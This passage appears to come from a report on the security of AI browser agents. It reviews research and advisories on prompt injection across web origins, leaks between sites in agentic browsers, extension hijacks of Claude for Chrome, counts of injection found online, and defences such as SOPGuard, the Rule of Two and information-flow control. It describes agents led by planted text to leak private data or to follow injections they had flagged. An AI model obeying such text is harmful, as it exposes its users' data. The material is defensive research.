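Some outside text reaches the model by less obvious routes. Suwansathit and colleagues list four OpenClaw advisories in which the software added text to the model's input without guarding against text written to look like an instruction. The text came from Slack channel descriptions, headers in error logs, names of linked resources and file paths. OpenClaw placed the Slack descriptions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy would therefore have ranked those descriptions above the user's request.

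Checking who sent a message is unreliable if the check uses a name that can change. OpenClaw lets users list the people whose messages the agent will accept, but Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which the software identified those people by changeable names. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, any user could get past the list by adopting a listed person's display name. On Telegram, anyone can claim a username that its owner has given up, much as a stranger could register Salesforce's lapsed domain. OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to confirm that messages from listed Telegram usernames got through. Since the fix, OpenClaw accepts only the permanent number that Telegram assigns to each account, and the test confirms that a listed username is not enough.

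Even a permanent account number identifies only the person who saved the text. If the employee pastes her assistant's summary of the supplier emails into the wiki, a sentence from the stranger's email may go with it. The page history will correctly show that she saved the text, but a colleague's assistant that later reads the page will find the stranger's sentence under her name.

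## What happens to the separation between websites when an agent reads across them?

The employee has her email, the company wiki and a supplier's delivery page open in separate browser tabs, and any of them may run code that she has no reason to trust. She can keep them all open because the browser enforces the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one website from reading data that belongs to another, so the supplier's scripts cannot read her mailbox.

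Browsers tell sites apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. The scheme is the part before the colon, usually http or https. The port is a number that identifies a particular program on the server. If the address leaves it out, browsers assume 80 for http and 443 for https. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, compare four addresses with the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

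| Address | Scheme | Host name | Port | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | https | www.example.com | 443 | No |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | http | example.com | 80 | No |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | http | www.example.com | 8080 | No |

A script can read another page's data only if all three parts match or the other site explicitly allows it. The same company probably owns all four of these addresses, but ownership isn't part of the comparison. Nobody has to keep a list of trustworthy sites, because the policy separates every origin from every other by default.

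### A route the policy doesn't cover

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, not people. If the employee copies an order number from an email and pastes it into a supplier's form, the data moves between origins, but the browser allows it because she moved it herself.

An agent built into the browser works much the same way. It reads a page, keeps what it read in its history, and may later type some of it into a different page. Neither page's scripts have read anything from the other page, so the policy never applies. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as a new automated channel between sites. Browser makers had assumed that all automated actions would come from scripts and that the user would do everything else.

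Browsers reinforce the policy with site isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes so that a page that takes over its own process can't reach the others. Agents have to work across these processes to be useful. Lee, Keum and colleagues tested two open-source agent browsers and seven browser extensions in *Site Isolation is Dead*. In all nine, an attacker who had already taken over one page's process could give the agent instructions or read its stored data. That attack first requires a serious browser bug, while most of the leaks in the rest of this section require only text.

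Many pages also contain a frame that displays a page from another site, such as an advertisement. The user sees one page, but the browser keeps the outer page and the embedded one apart. An agent asked to summarise the page may read both.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built test websites on separate domains and asked each agent questions that it could answer only by reading particular parts of those sites. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

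| Agent | Reads embedded pages from other origins | Reads other tabs from other origins | Reads hidden passwords | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
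| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A hidden password here is one that the user has typed into a page and that appears on the screen as dots.

The four agents that read embedded pages from other origins could also type into pages, so they could carry information from one site to another. Edge restricted access to embedded pages but read every open tab without asking. This was less dangerous because its agent couldn't act on a page. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension, could even run its own scripts inside pages, including embedded ones from other origins.

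The table records what each agent did, which may be less than it was able to do. Firefox's agent was designed to receive only the text of the outer page, when the user clicked a button. It is less clear what limited ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode, which sometimes included embedded content in early trials and then stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model was still receiving that content but not using it. If so, a change to the model could make it include embedded content again.

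Researchers carried out a complete data theft on one product, ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. An outer page obtained the content of an embedded page from another origin, and in a second version the embedded page obtained the outer page's content. The second version matters more in practice because many pages with private data embed advertisements. The first is harder to use because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them, and browsers may withhold the cookies that would log the user in there.

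Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the other conditions for the same attack, but their models refused to follow instructions in a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to write sophisticated injections and warn that a better one might work. So in those products, a boundary that the browser used to enforce for every script now depends on how well a model resists injection.

Some agents also carried information from one site to another over time. Late in the experiments, Comet correctly listed the animals a fictional Alice liked, using information from pages it had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a false page could enter an agent's memory in the same way. A user who once visited a fake bank site might later ask for the bank's phone number and get the fake site's number, even if the agent had recognised the site as fraudulent at the time. They didn't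 demonstrate this case, which wouldn't require an injected instruction.

The researchers reported their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper appeared. The project page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April, is inconsistent about Firefox, listing it both as having declined for the same reason as OpenAI and as not having replied.

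OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the Atlas demonstration as a full proof of concept. The disagreement may be about what counts as an injection. In the researchers' basic test, the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions. Getting an agent to follow them in that case is much easier than getting it to depart from its user's request. OpenAI could fairly say such a test doesn't show that its model's defences fail. But the study examined what happens once they fail, and OpenAI has said they sometimes will.

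### Measuring leaks between sites

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a set of tests that measures how often an agent moves private data between origins. They tested five browsers with six models. Three browsers were open-source (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS), and the other two were Comet and ChatGPT Atlas.

In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on a site that holds private information, such as a bank or an airline. The user then gives it another ordinary task on a different site, such as replying to a comment. The second page contains a planted request for the private information. The researchers paired ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for a total of 50 pairings. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote the exact targeted data into the second page.

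When the researchers wrote the planted text by hand, violation rates in the open-source browsers ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the browser, the model and the pairing. When another model repeatedly revised the text, the lowest rate rose to 31%. Comet and Atlas need a person to operate them, so the researchers ran each pairing only three times, which is too few to draw conclusions about any one pairing. Across all pairings, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150.

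BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of private site, but to Google Forms in 81% to 100%. Forms exist to collect information, so a request for more information probably looks like part of the task. The attacker in these tests also controlled the whole form, but only a comment or post on Reddit.

These rates are far higher than Guo and colleagues measured for planted instructions, even with the same model, GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues tailored each planted text to its page, which probably accounts for some of the gap. They didn't test GPT-5.6 or the Claude 5 models, which might have done much better. The private data was also still in the agent's history when it reached the second site. Starting a new conversation between the two sites would have removed it, at least in a browser that doesn't carry memories between conversations.

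Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. They embedded a page containing private information in a page from another origin, and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied private data into the outer site in every run, with all three models they tried. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted text, the researchers saw no violations.

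The 100% rate follows almost directly from the request, because an agent that can see the embedded page and has to summarise everything will include it. The rate is a poor guide to how often this happens to real users, particularly since many private pages block embedding. But the result shows that better resistance to injection can't prevent this, because the agent was only following its user's instructions.

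### Asking before data crosses

The same team built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. It applies the same-origin comparison to the agent's own actions:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label that gives the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. A summary of two sites carries both origins.
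3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows the user which sites are involved. The agent continues only if the user approves.

It is difficult to decide which labels a new piece of text should inherit. Labeling it with every origin in the agent's history would trigger a warning for almost anything the agent wrote after visiting a few sites, so SOPGuard instead asks the model which earlier data it used. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels assigned by people, using a score that is 1 when the two sets of origins are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 on average with data from two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

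With SOPGuard, the violation rate on the benchmark fell to zero, with or without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer than in the original browser. The largest increase raised the average time from about 55 seconds to 58. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so zero violations means that SOPGuard caught the transfers in time to ask. They didn't test whether people would refuse the harmful ones, and people who see many warnings tend to approve them. The benchmark's attacks tried to make the agent move data. An attack on the labelling itself might be harder to stop, because the model that supplies the labels has also read the attacker's text.

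SOPGuard would also prompt the user about some harmless transfers, because its origin labels record where the agent found data, which may not be where the data came from. Suppose the employee wants her assistant to type an order number from a supplier's email into the supplier's tracking form. The assistant read the number in her webmail, so the label gives the webmail's origin, which differs from the supplier's. SOPGuard would interrupt her even though the supplier issued the number.

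### Limiting which sites an agent can combine

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* proposes a stricter version of the same idea. The security company tested several browsers with agents, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It divides such a browser into four trust zones:

- The chat context is the agent's conversation and working memory on the user's computer.
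- Third-party servers run the model, if another company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that an attacker controls.

Every tool that the agent has moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the risky movements into four kinds:

| Movement | What happens |
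|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the chat context |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes something on a website, such as which account the user is logged in to |
| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in a request to the external network |

Prompt injection alone can make an agent give false answers. If the agent can also send out what is in its context, the attacker can read the user's conversation. If it can also bring in data from sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can get that data too. Trail of Bits demonstrated such a leak, which worked because the agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies. In another demonstration, a page led the agent to log the user in to the attacker's account, where she might enter private information, believing the account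 was her own.

Under Trail of Bits' proposed rule, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can send them only to that origin. Once it contains two or more, the agent can't send any, because nobody can tell which site influenced what the model wrote.

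This is easier to enforce than SOPGuard's labels, since the software has to track only what the agent has read, not which parts it used. But it would stop the employee's summary almost at once, because after reading her webmail the assistant couldn't look up the part number on the wiki or fetch the supplier's delivery page. Trail of Bits says the idea needs further research and careful design. For the short term, it suggests running the agent's tools without the user's logins, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent in the browser.

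In Chrome, Google lets an agent use several sites but tries to choose them for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which divide the permitted origins into read-only ones and read-writable ones, where the agent can also click and type. If an embedded page's origin is in neither group, the browser doesn't pass that page's content to the model. An agent collecting a recipe's ingredients might therefore read the recipe site and fill a cart at a grocer's without seeing the advertisements on either.

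When the agent wants to use a new origin, a separate component called a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't see web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it. Chrome also restricts addresses the model composes to ones already known to be public, much as OpenAI does. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable group. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner could still get Gemini to read embedded pages from other origins a few weeks later.

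It remains unclear how the gating function should decide what is relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google hasn't explained how the function does this or how well it withstands malicious input. Keeping web content away from the function protects it but gives it less information to decide with. The employee's request mentions the week's supplier emails but names no websites, so whether a particular delivery page belongs to the task depends on what the emails say, and the function can't read them. It could rely on an explanation from the agent, whose model has read the stranger's email, or ask the employee, which would give her one more prompt to answer.

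Even when the right sites are chosen, data can still pass from any permitted site to any writable one. If a task legitimately involves both a payroll site and a public forum, data could move between them, and the browser would depend on its other checks, such as asking the user before the agent sends a message.

### Who can give the agent orders

All of these designs assume that the agent's instructions come from its user. Several products have also relied on an origin to verify this. The Claude for Chrome extension accepts some messages from pages at claude.ai, Anthropic's own site. In late April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension trusted this origin without checking which script on the page sent the message. Browser extensions can add their own scripts to web pages, so another extension could give Claude instructions from inside a claude.ai page, a flaw LayerX named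 ClaudeBleed.

In May, Anthropic stopped pages from sending Claude arbitrary text and limited them to starting nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of the nine, because Claude for Chrome didn't distinguish a person's click from one generated by a script. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran without a prompt. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

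Manifold also reported that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off permission checks. It sent both reports on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed them. Anthropic said it was already tracking the cause of the click problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the side-panel report as information only, because only the extension itself could set that address.

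Anthropic's point about the side panel was reasonable, because an attacker would need another flaw to use it. Closing a duplicate report is also normal if someone fixes the original. But Anthropic marked the original resolved before 9 June, and on 7 July Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed the finding. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly to the findings.

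To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the user's browser, and an extension with broad permissions could read the user's Gmail without Claude's help. The flaw matters most for an extension that has access to claude.ai and little else, because it could use the agent to reach mail and documents on sites it couldn't otherwise access.

Anthropic took Claude's Chrome extension out of beta in late August and offers it on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). The following month, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported the same kind of misplaced trust in five products, including Claude's extension. In each product, the part of the agent inside the browser accepted commands from one trusted web page, which researchers at Forever Security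 altered using a separate extension. They could then direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. In Chrome, they could read the user's files and turn on the camera and microphone.

These were demonstrations that required the user to have the attacker's extension installed. Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge one in July. Forever Security says Anthropic paid it $600 for the Claude finding. In all these cases, the commands came from the right origin, but from a script that didn't belong to the site's owner.

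### Harmless transfers and harmful ones

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is the wrong goal, because many useful tasks need data to cross between origins and some harmful transfers stay within one. Their system, also called SPIDES, labels individual parts of a page instead of whole sites. They illustrate each reason with one example from a set of 28 linked test websites.

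In the first example, the user wants to know whether a discount on a speaker, advertised on a deals website, is genuine. The agent has to take the product's name from that site and search another site for the regular price. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. The product's name wasn't private and the user had asked for the comparison, so these requests protected nobody.

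This supports the claim that crossing an origin is a poor sign of danger, but the user would have had only one or two questions to answer, and she knew she had asked for a price check. The example also isn't typical. Across all the ordinary tasks, SOPGuard prompted for approval an average of 0.22 times per completed task, compared with 1.84 times for SPIDES, which guards against more kinds of attack.

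In the other, more damaging example, a stranger on a social network sends the user a direct message instructing the agent to copy her private recovery email address into her public profile. The message, the private address and the profile all belong to the same origin. SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

To get that figure, Zverev and colleagues assumed that the model would always obey such a message. Their test software carried out the attacker's chosen actions once the model had read it, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would obey. The result shows that SOPGuard can't intervene when the model is fooled. Trail of Bits had already found the same weakness in a real product, where a direct message on Instagram led an agent to reveal the user's contacts or parts of other messages. The rule Trail of Bits proposed would have blocked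 requests to an outside server in that case but allowed the agent to send the data through Instagram's own chat.

Under the same worst-case assumption, between 53.2% and 73.2% of all the attacks in the benchmark succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Half of the attacks tried to make the agent take an action, such as placing an order, which SOPGuard was not designed to prevent. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' tests, where every attack moved data between origins and SOPGuard worked as designed. A check on origins stops a bank balance from being posted to a public forum, but it misses a leak within the forum.

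For the employee, the most important origin is probably her webmail. It contains the stranger's message, her confidential correspondence and the form for writing a reply. If the assistant quoted a confidential message in a reply to the stranger, the text would leave the company without being typed into a page from another origin. SPIDES improves on this by marking the stranger's message as untrusted, but its labels for who may read something also consist of the user and a list of origins. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site.

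## How much of this has happened outside tests?

Zverev and colleagues assumed a model that always obeys, and in most of the other cases so far, researchers wrote the attack themselves. This evidence shows that an attack can work, but not how often strangers try one or how often a company loses data.

Repaired flaws such as EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak are good evidence that a route existed in a product people were using, but poor evidence of how often attacks happen. Nobody knows whether anyone else had found the same flaws, and a count of flaws depends heavily on where researchers looked, as it did with OpenClaw.

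Injected text on a public website is evidence that someone is trying to manipulate agents, but agents may ignore it or never read it. Even when a loss is confirmed, something other than injected text may have caused it.

### Counting injected text

Four groups have published measurements of injected text in ordinary use. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google searched the same archive at several dates. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data the company collected for *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The *AI Security Report 2026*, which the security company Check Point Research published on 14 July 2026, covers prompts sent to AI systems.

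| Measured by | Where they looked | Result | Sells protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts | No |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | Malicious injections up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Yes, and makes AI agents |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' own data, total not given | 12 cases described, plus percentages by purpose | Yes |
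| Check Point Research | Check Point's own data, total not given | Detections of long malicious prompts up about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% | Yes |

All of these results count attempts. None is a count of agents that obeyed.

Khodayari and colleagues give the most complete account of their method. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, found 27,860 matches and reviewed them by hand, grouping similar ones. Fewer than half were real injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Real injections appeared on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

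People often quote a larger total from the same study, 15,387. That total includes 3,312 injections the researchers found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, so it shouldn't be used to calculate a rate per 1.2 billion addresses.

Websites' own operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The last two groups are more worrying for a company with an allowlist, because outsiders wrote the injections, which can appear even if the site's owner is trustworthy.

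Few of the people who wrote these injections seem to have wanted anyone's data. Of the full set of 15,387, Khodayari and colleagues classified 8,469 as attempts to make a model produce garbage, 4,093 as objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 as attempts to expose a bot, for example by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. (An injection could count towards more than one purpose.) Only 13 sought private information, with nine asking for the developer's standing instructions and four for secrets. Many of the injections are attempts by website owners to annoy, detect or turn away automated visitors, and they tend to stay up. Of the pages that the researchers could check in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection.

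Google came to a similar view. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the results and then reviewed them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. They did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, and the 32% rise partly supports this. But Google gives no count, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

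Unit 42's results look more alarming. It classified 14.2% of attempts as meant to destroy data, whereas attempts to run harmful commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' set. The two samples evidently differ, since Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of its injections were in plain view on the page, while Khodayari and colleagues found at least 87% of theirs hidden from human readers. Unit 42 also gives no total, so readers can't tell how many cases its 14.2% represents.

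Unit 42 also graded severity by what the writer of each attempt seemed to want, because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. It therefore gave a critical rating to a visible request for company information in the copyright notice of one person's website. Its most convincing case is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, with hidden text intended to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. A fraudster had an obvious motive to write that text, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a reviewing system in use.

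### What the fivefold rise measures

The fivefold rise Check Point reported was only in long malicious prompts, which went from roughly 0.2% in March to nearly 1% in May. Detections of short ones stayed about level. Check Point Research links the long prompts to indirect injection because long prompts are more typical of agents that read web pages and documents. That inference is reasonable, but a prompt's length doesn't establish where the malicious text came from.

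The rate could also rise without more attackers. Check Point notes that prompts grew longer as companies adopted agents, because they now included whole pages and the output of other tools. A change of customers or an update to the detector might also raise the rate. Check Point doesn't say how many prompts it inspected.

False alarms matter a great deal at rates this low. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms alone account for about half of a 1% detection rate. Check Point's detector may do much better, but the company gives no error rate alongside the trend. Sophos, another security company, says in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that security teams' own documents are full of language that can set off such a detector. I take the figure as a sign that agents are meeting more suspicious text, not as an estimate of the number of attacks.

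### Whether the text found online works

Khodayari and colleagues tested a sample of 100 different injections they had found. They gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed models such as OpenAI's did so in five of 800 runs.

Small models followed 8% of injections when they received the page as plain text, which removes the markup that would show a sentence was hidden. The rates were lower with the page's full code, partly because the pages were often too long and the model failed to produce a usable answer in a fifth to a quarter of those runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

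These results fit the high resistance that developers report for current models, but they are weaker evidence about theft. The models had no tools and no private data, so the worst outcome was a bad summary, and most of the injections weren't written to steal anything. An attacker who tailors a text to one company's assistant might do considerably better.

Some people outside research have written hidden instructions with a clearer purpose. According to Check Point, Microsoft counted 50 cases in which a link offering an AI summary also carried such instructions. Clicking the link saved a lasting note in the user's AI assistant's memory that the company behind it was a trustworthy source. The 31 companies responsible were ordinary businesses seeking better recommendations. Check Point also cites research by the security company Forcepoint, which confirmed ten injections aimed at fraud, destroying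 data or stealing access keys.

Sophos describes a more serious case, a campaign of at least 19 malicious software packages with names resembling legitimate programming tools. Injected text in the packages led AI assistants to collect developers' keys and send them out. Sophos doesn't say how many victims there were. The injection was only part of the attack, because the developers had already installed the attacker's software, and software running under their accounts can often read such keys without an assistant's help.

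A search of the public web would have missed the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, because they began with an email, a link or an enquiry form and the text ended up in places that Common Crawl doesn't cover. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that a site can show an injection to AI agents alone, and that their phrase list would miss most disguised or non-English text. They regard their count as a lower bound. The most relevant number for the employee in the supplier example would be how many injected emails reach inboxes like hers, which these web searches can't measure.

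### A large theft without prompt injection

In August 2025, thieves took data from many companies by using access those companies had given to Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce records, and Drift then held access tokens that let it read those records on their behalf.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, including records of customers, users and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce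 revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though this figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

In Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, later got into Drift's cloud environment, and took the tokens from there. The thieves didn't need to mislead a model, so a model that resisted every injection would have made no difference. A list of domains that the agent could contact wouldn't have helped either, because the thieves sent their requests from their own machines.

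The theft still shows how much can depend on delegated authority. One supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers, so a single intrusion exposed all of those customers. Larsen and colleagues found no fault in Salesforce's core platform, which answered requests that carried valid tokens.

Sophos reports a similar breach in April 2026 at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. An employee had signed up for Context.ai, an AI productivity tool, with a work account and granted it every permission it requested. Attackers compromised Context.ai, obtained its tokens and used them to get into Vercel's internal systems, again without needing to inject any text.

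A boundary can fail even without an attacker, for instance if a misconfigured network lets an agent under test reach real systems outside the test environment.

### Why the number of losses is uncertain

The Drift thieves deleted the records of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived. Google published the unusual IP addresses and software the thieves had used to connect, which companies could then look for in their own logs.

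An agent that follows injected text would leave much less evidence. It would use its normal software and servers and its own valid token, so the log entry would look like those from its ordinary work. The user might not notice anything either, as in most of Lan and colleagues' successful attacks.

To find the cause, an investigator would need a copy of what the agent read just before it made the request. Sophos recommends that companies record and analyse prompts as they do other security logs, partly because this can expose injection attempts. Without such a record, a company might discover a data leak but never learn that an email caused it.

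Companies that know what happened may not publish all of it. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or its cloud environment, or why the tokens were stored there. The Drift theft is one of the better documented cases because so many customers were affected and Google investigated it.

For these reasons, the known losses from prompt injection are probably an undercount. But the threat can also be exaggerated, since many disclosures come from companies that sell protection against it. The flaws they report are usually real, but the companies choose which results to publish and how to describe them.

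Unit 42 writes that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection, but its evidence is mostly text whose effect it couldn't observe. Check Point cites Khodayari and colleagues' web search as evidence that these attacks have "moved from proof-of-concept to routine use", although Khodayari and colleagues concluded that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat". News coverage can also exaggerate the threat. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a web slowly filling with traps for agents, although Google's researchers had found mostly pranks and experiments.

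Companies that sell agents have the opposite incentive. Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of a real EchoLeak attack may well be true, but its weight as evidence depends on whether Microsoft had records that could distinguish an attack from an employee's ordinary question.

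## Can the boundary follow the data and the action instead of the place?

Approved domains, internal networks and browser origins all define the boundary by place, but data can reach the wrong person without leaving the permitted places. Some researchers have therefore proposed rules based on what private data the agent holds, whose text may have influenced it, and what it is about to do.

### Giving up one ability out of three

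The simplest rules limit what an agent can do at all. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users never to combine three capabilities:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data

If an agent can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out, a stranger can use that text to make it find private data and send it to them. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that this is the only reliable protection and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. He dismisses filters that stop 99% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

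Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session must not run autonomously, and needs at least a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that involves no theft, such as deleting a file. The rule's form comes partly from Google's Chromium browser project, whose programmers have since 2019 avoided combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code.

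The employee's assistant has all three of Meta's properties. It reads strangers' emails, it can open her mailbox and the company wiki, and it sends requests to suppliers' websites. Meta suggests several ways to bring a similar email agent within the rule. One is to let it read email only from trusted senders, but her assistant would then miss any new supplier. Another is to remove its access to private data, but then it would have no mailbox to read. Meta also suggests letting the agent send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This would work for her summary, but the assistant couldn't do unattended work for new contacts, such as answering a stranger's question from the order records.

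Meta lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. For example, the agent can research on the web, then give up outside communication before it opens internal files. That order doesn't work for the summary, because the assistant has to read the emails to learn which delivery pages to fetch.

Both rules apply to everything the agent does. Once the agent has read private data and a stranger's email, the rules treat sending a supplier its own order number the same as sending the supplier the payroll file.

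### Labels for readers and sources

In information-flow control, software attaches two labels to every piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written or influenced it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

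In its strict form, the rule for sending a value *v* to a recipient *r* has two conditions:

1. *r* ∈ readers(*v*), so the recipient is someone who may read the value.
2. No untrusted text chose the action or the recipient.

Labels carry over to anything the agent makes from existing data. If it combines *x* and *y* into *z*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and *z* is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is. When Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

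In the supplier example, the software can treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests. The employee and the supplier may then read that supplier's email, and the employee and the stranger may read the stranger's. All staff may read the wiki page about the part. Only the employee may read all of these sources, so only she may read the summary. She is also the recipient, and her request led to the summary, so the software shows it to her. Much of the summary's content is untrusted, but the rule allows that as long as untrusted text didn't choose the action or the recipient.

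Suppose the stranger's email leads the model to propose sending a confidential price list to an outside address. The transfer fails the first condition because only the purchasing department may read the price list. It fails the second because both the action and the address came from the stranger's email. The software would refuse the transfer if it failed either condition.

| Transfer | Permitted readers | What chose the action and recipient | Decision |
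|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the employee | Employee | Her request | Allow |
| Order number to the supplier that issued it | Employee and supplier | Her request and the company's supplier list | Allow |
| Price list to an outside address | Purchasing department | The stranger's email | Refuse |
| Summary to her manager | Employee | Her request | Refuse |

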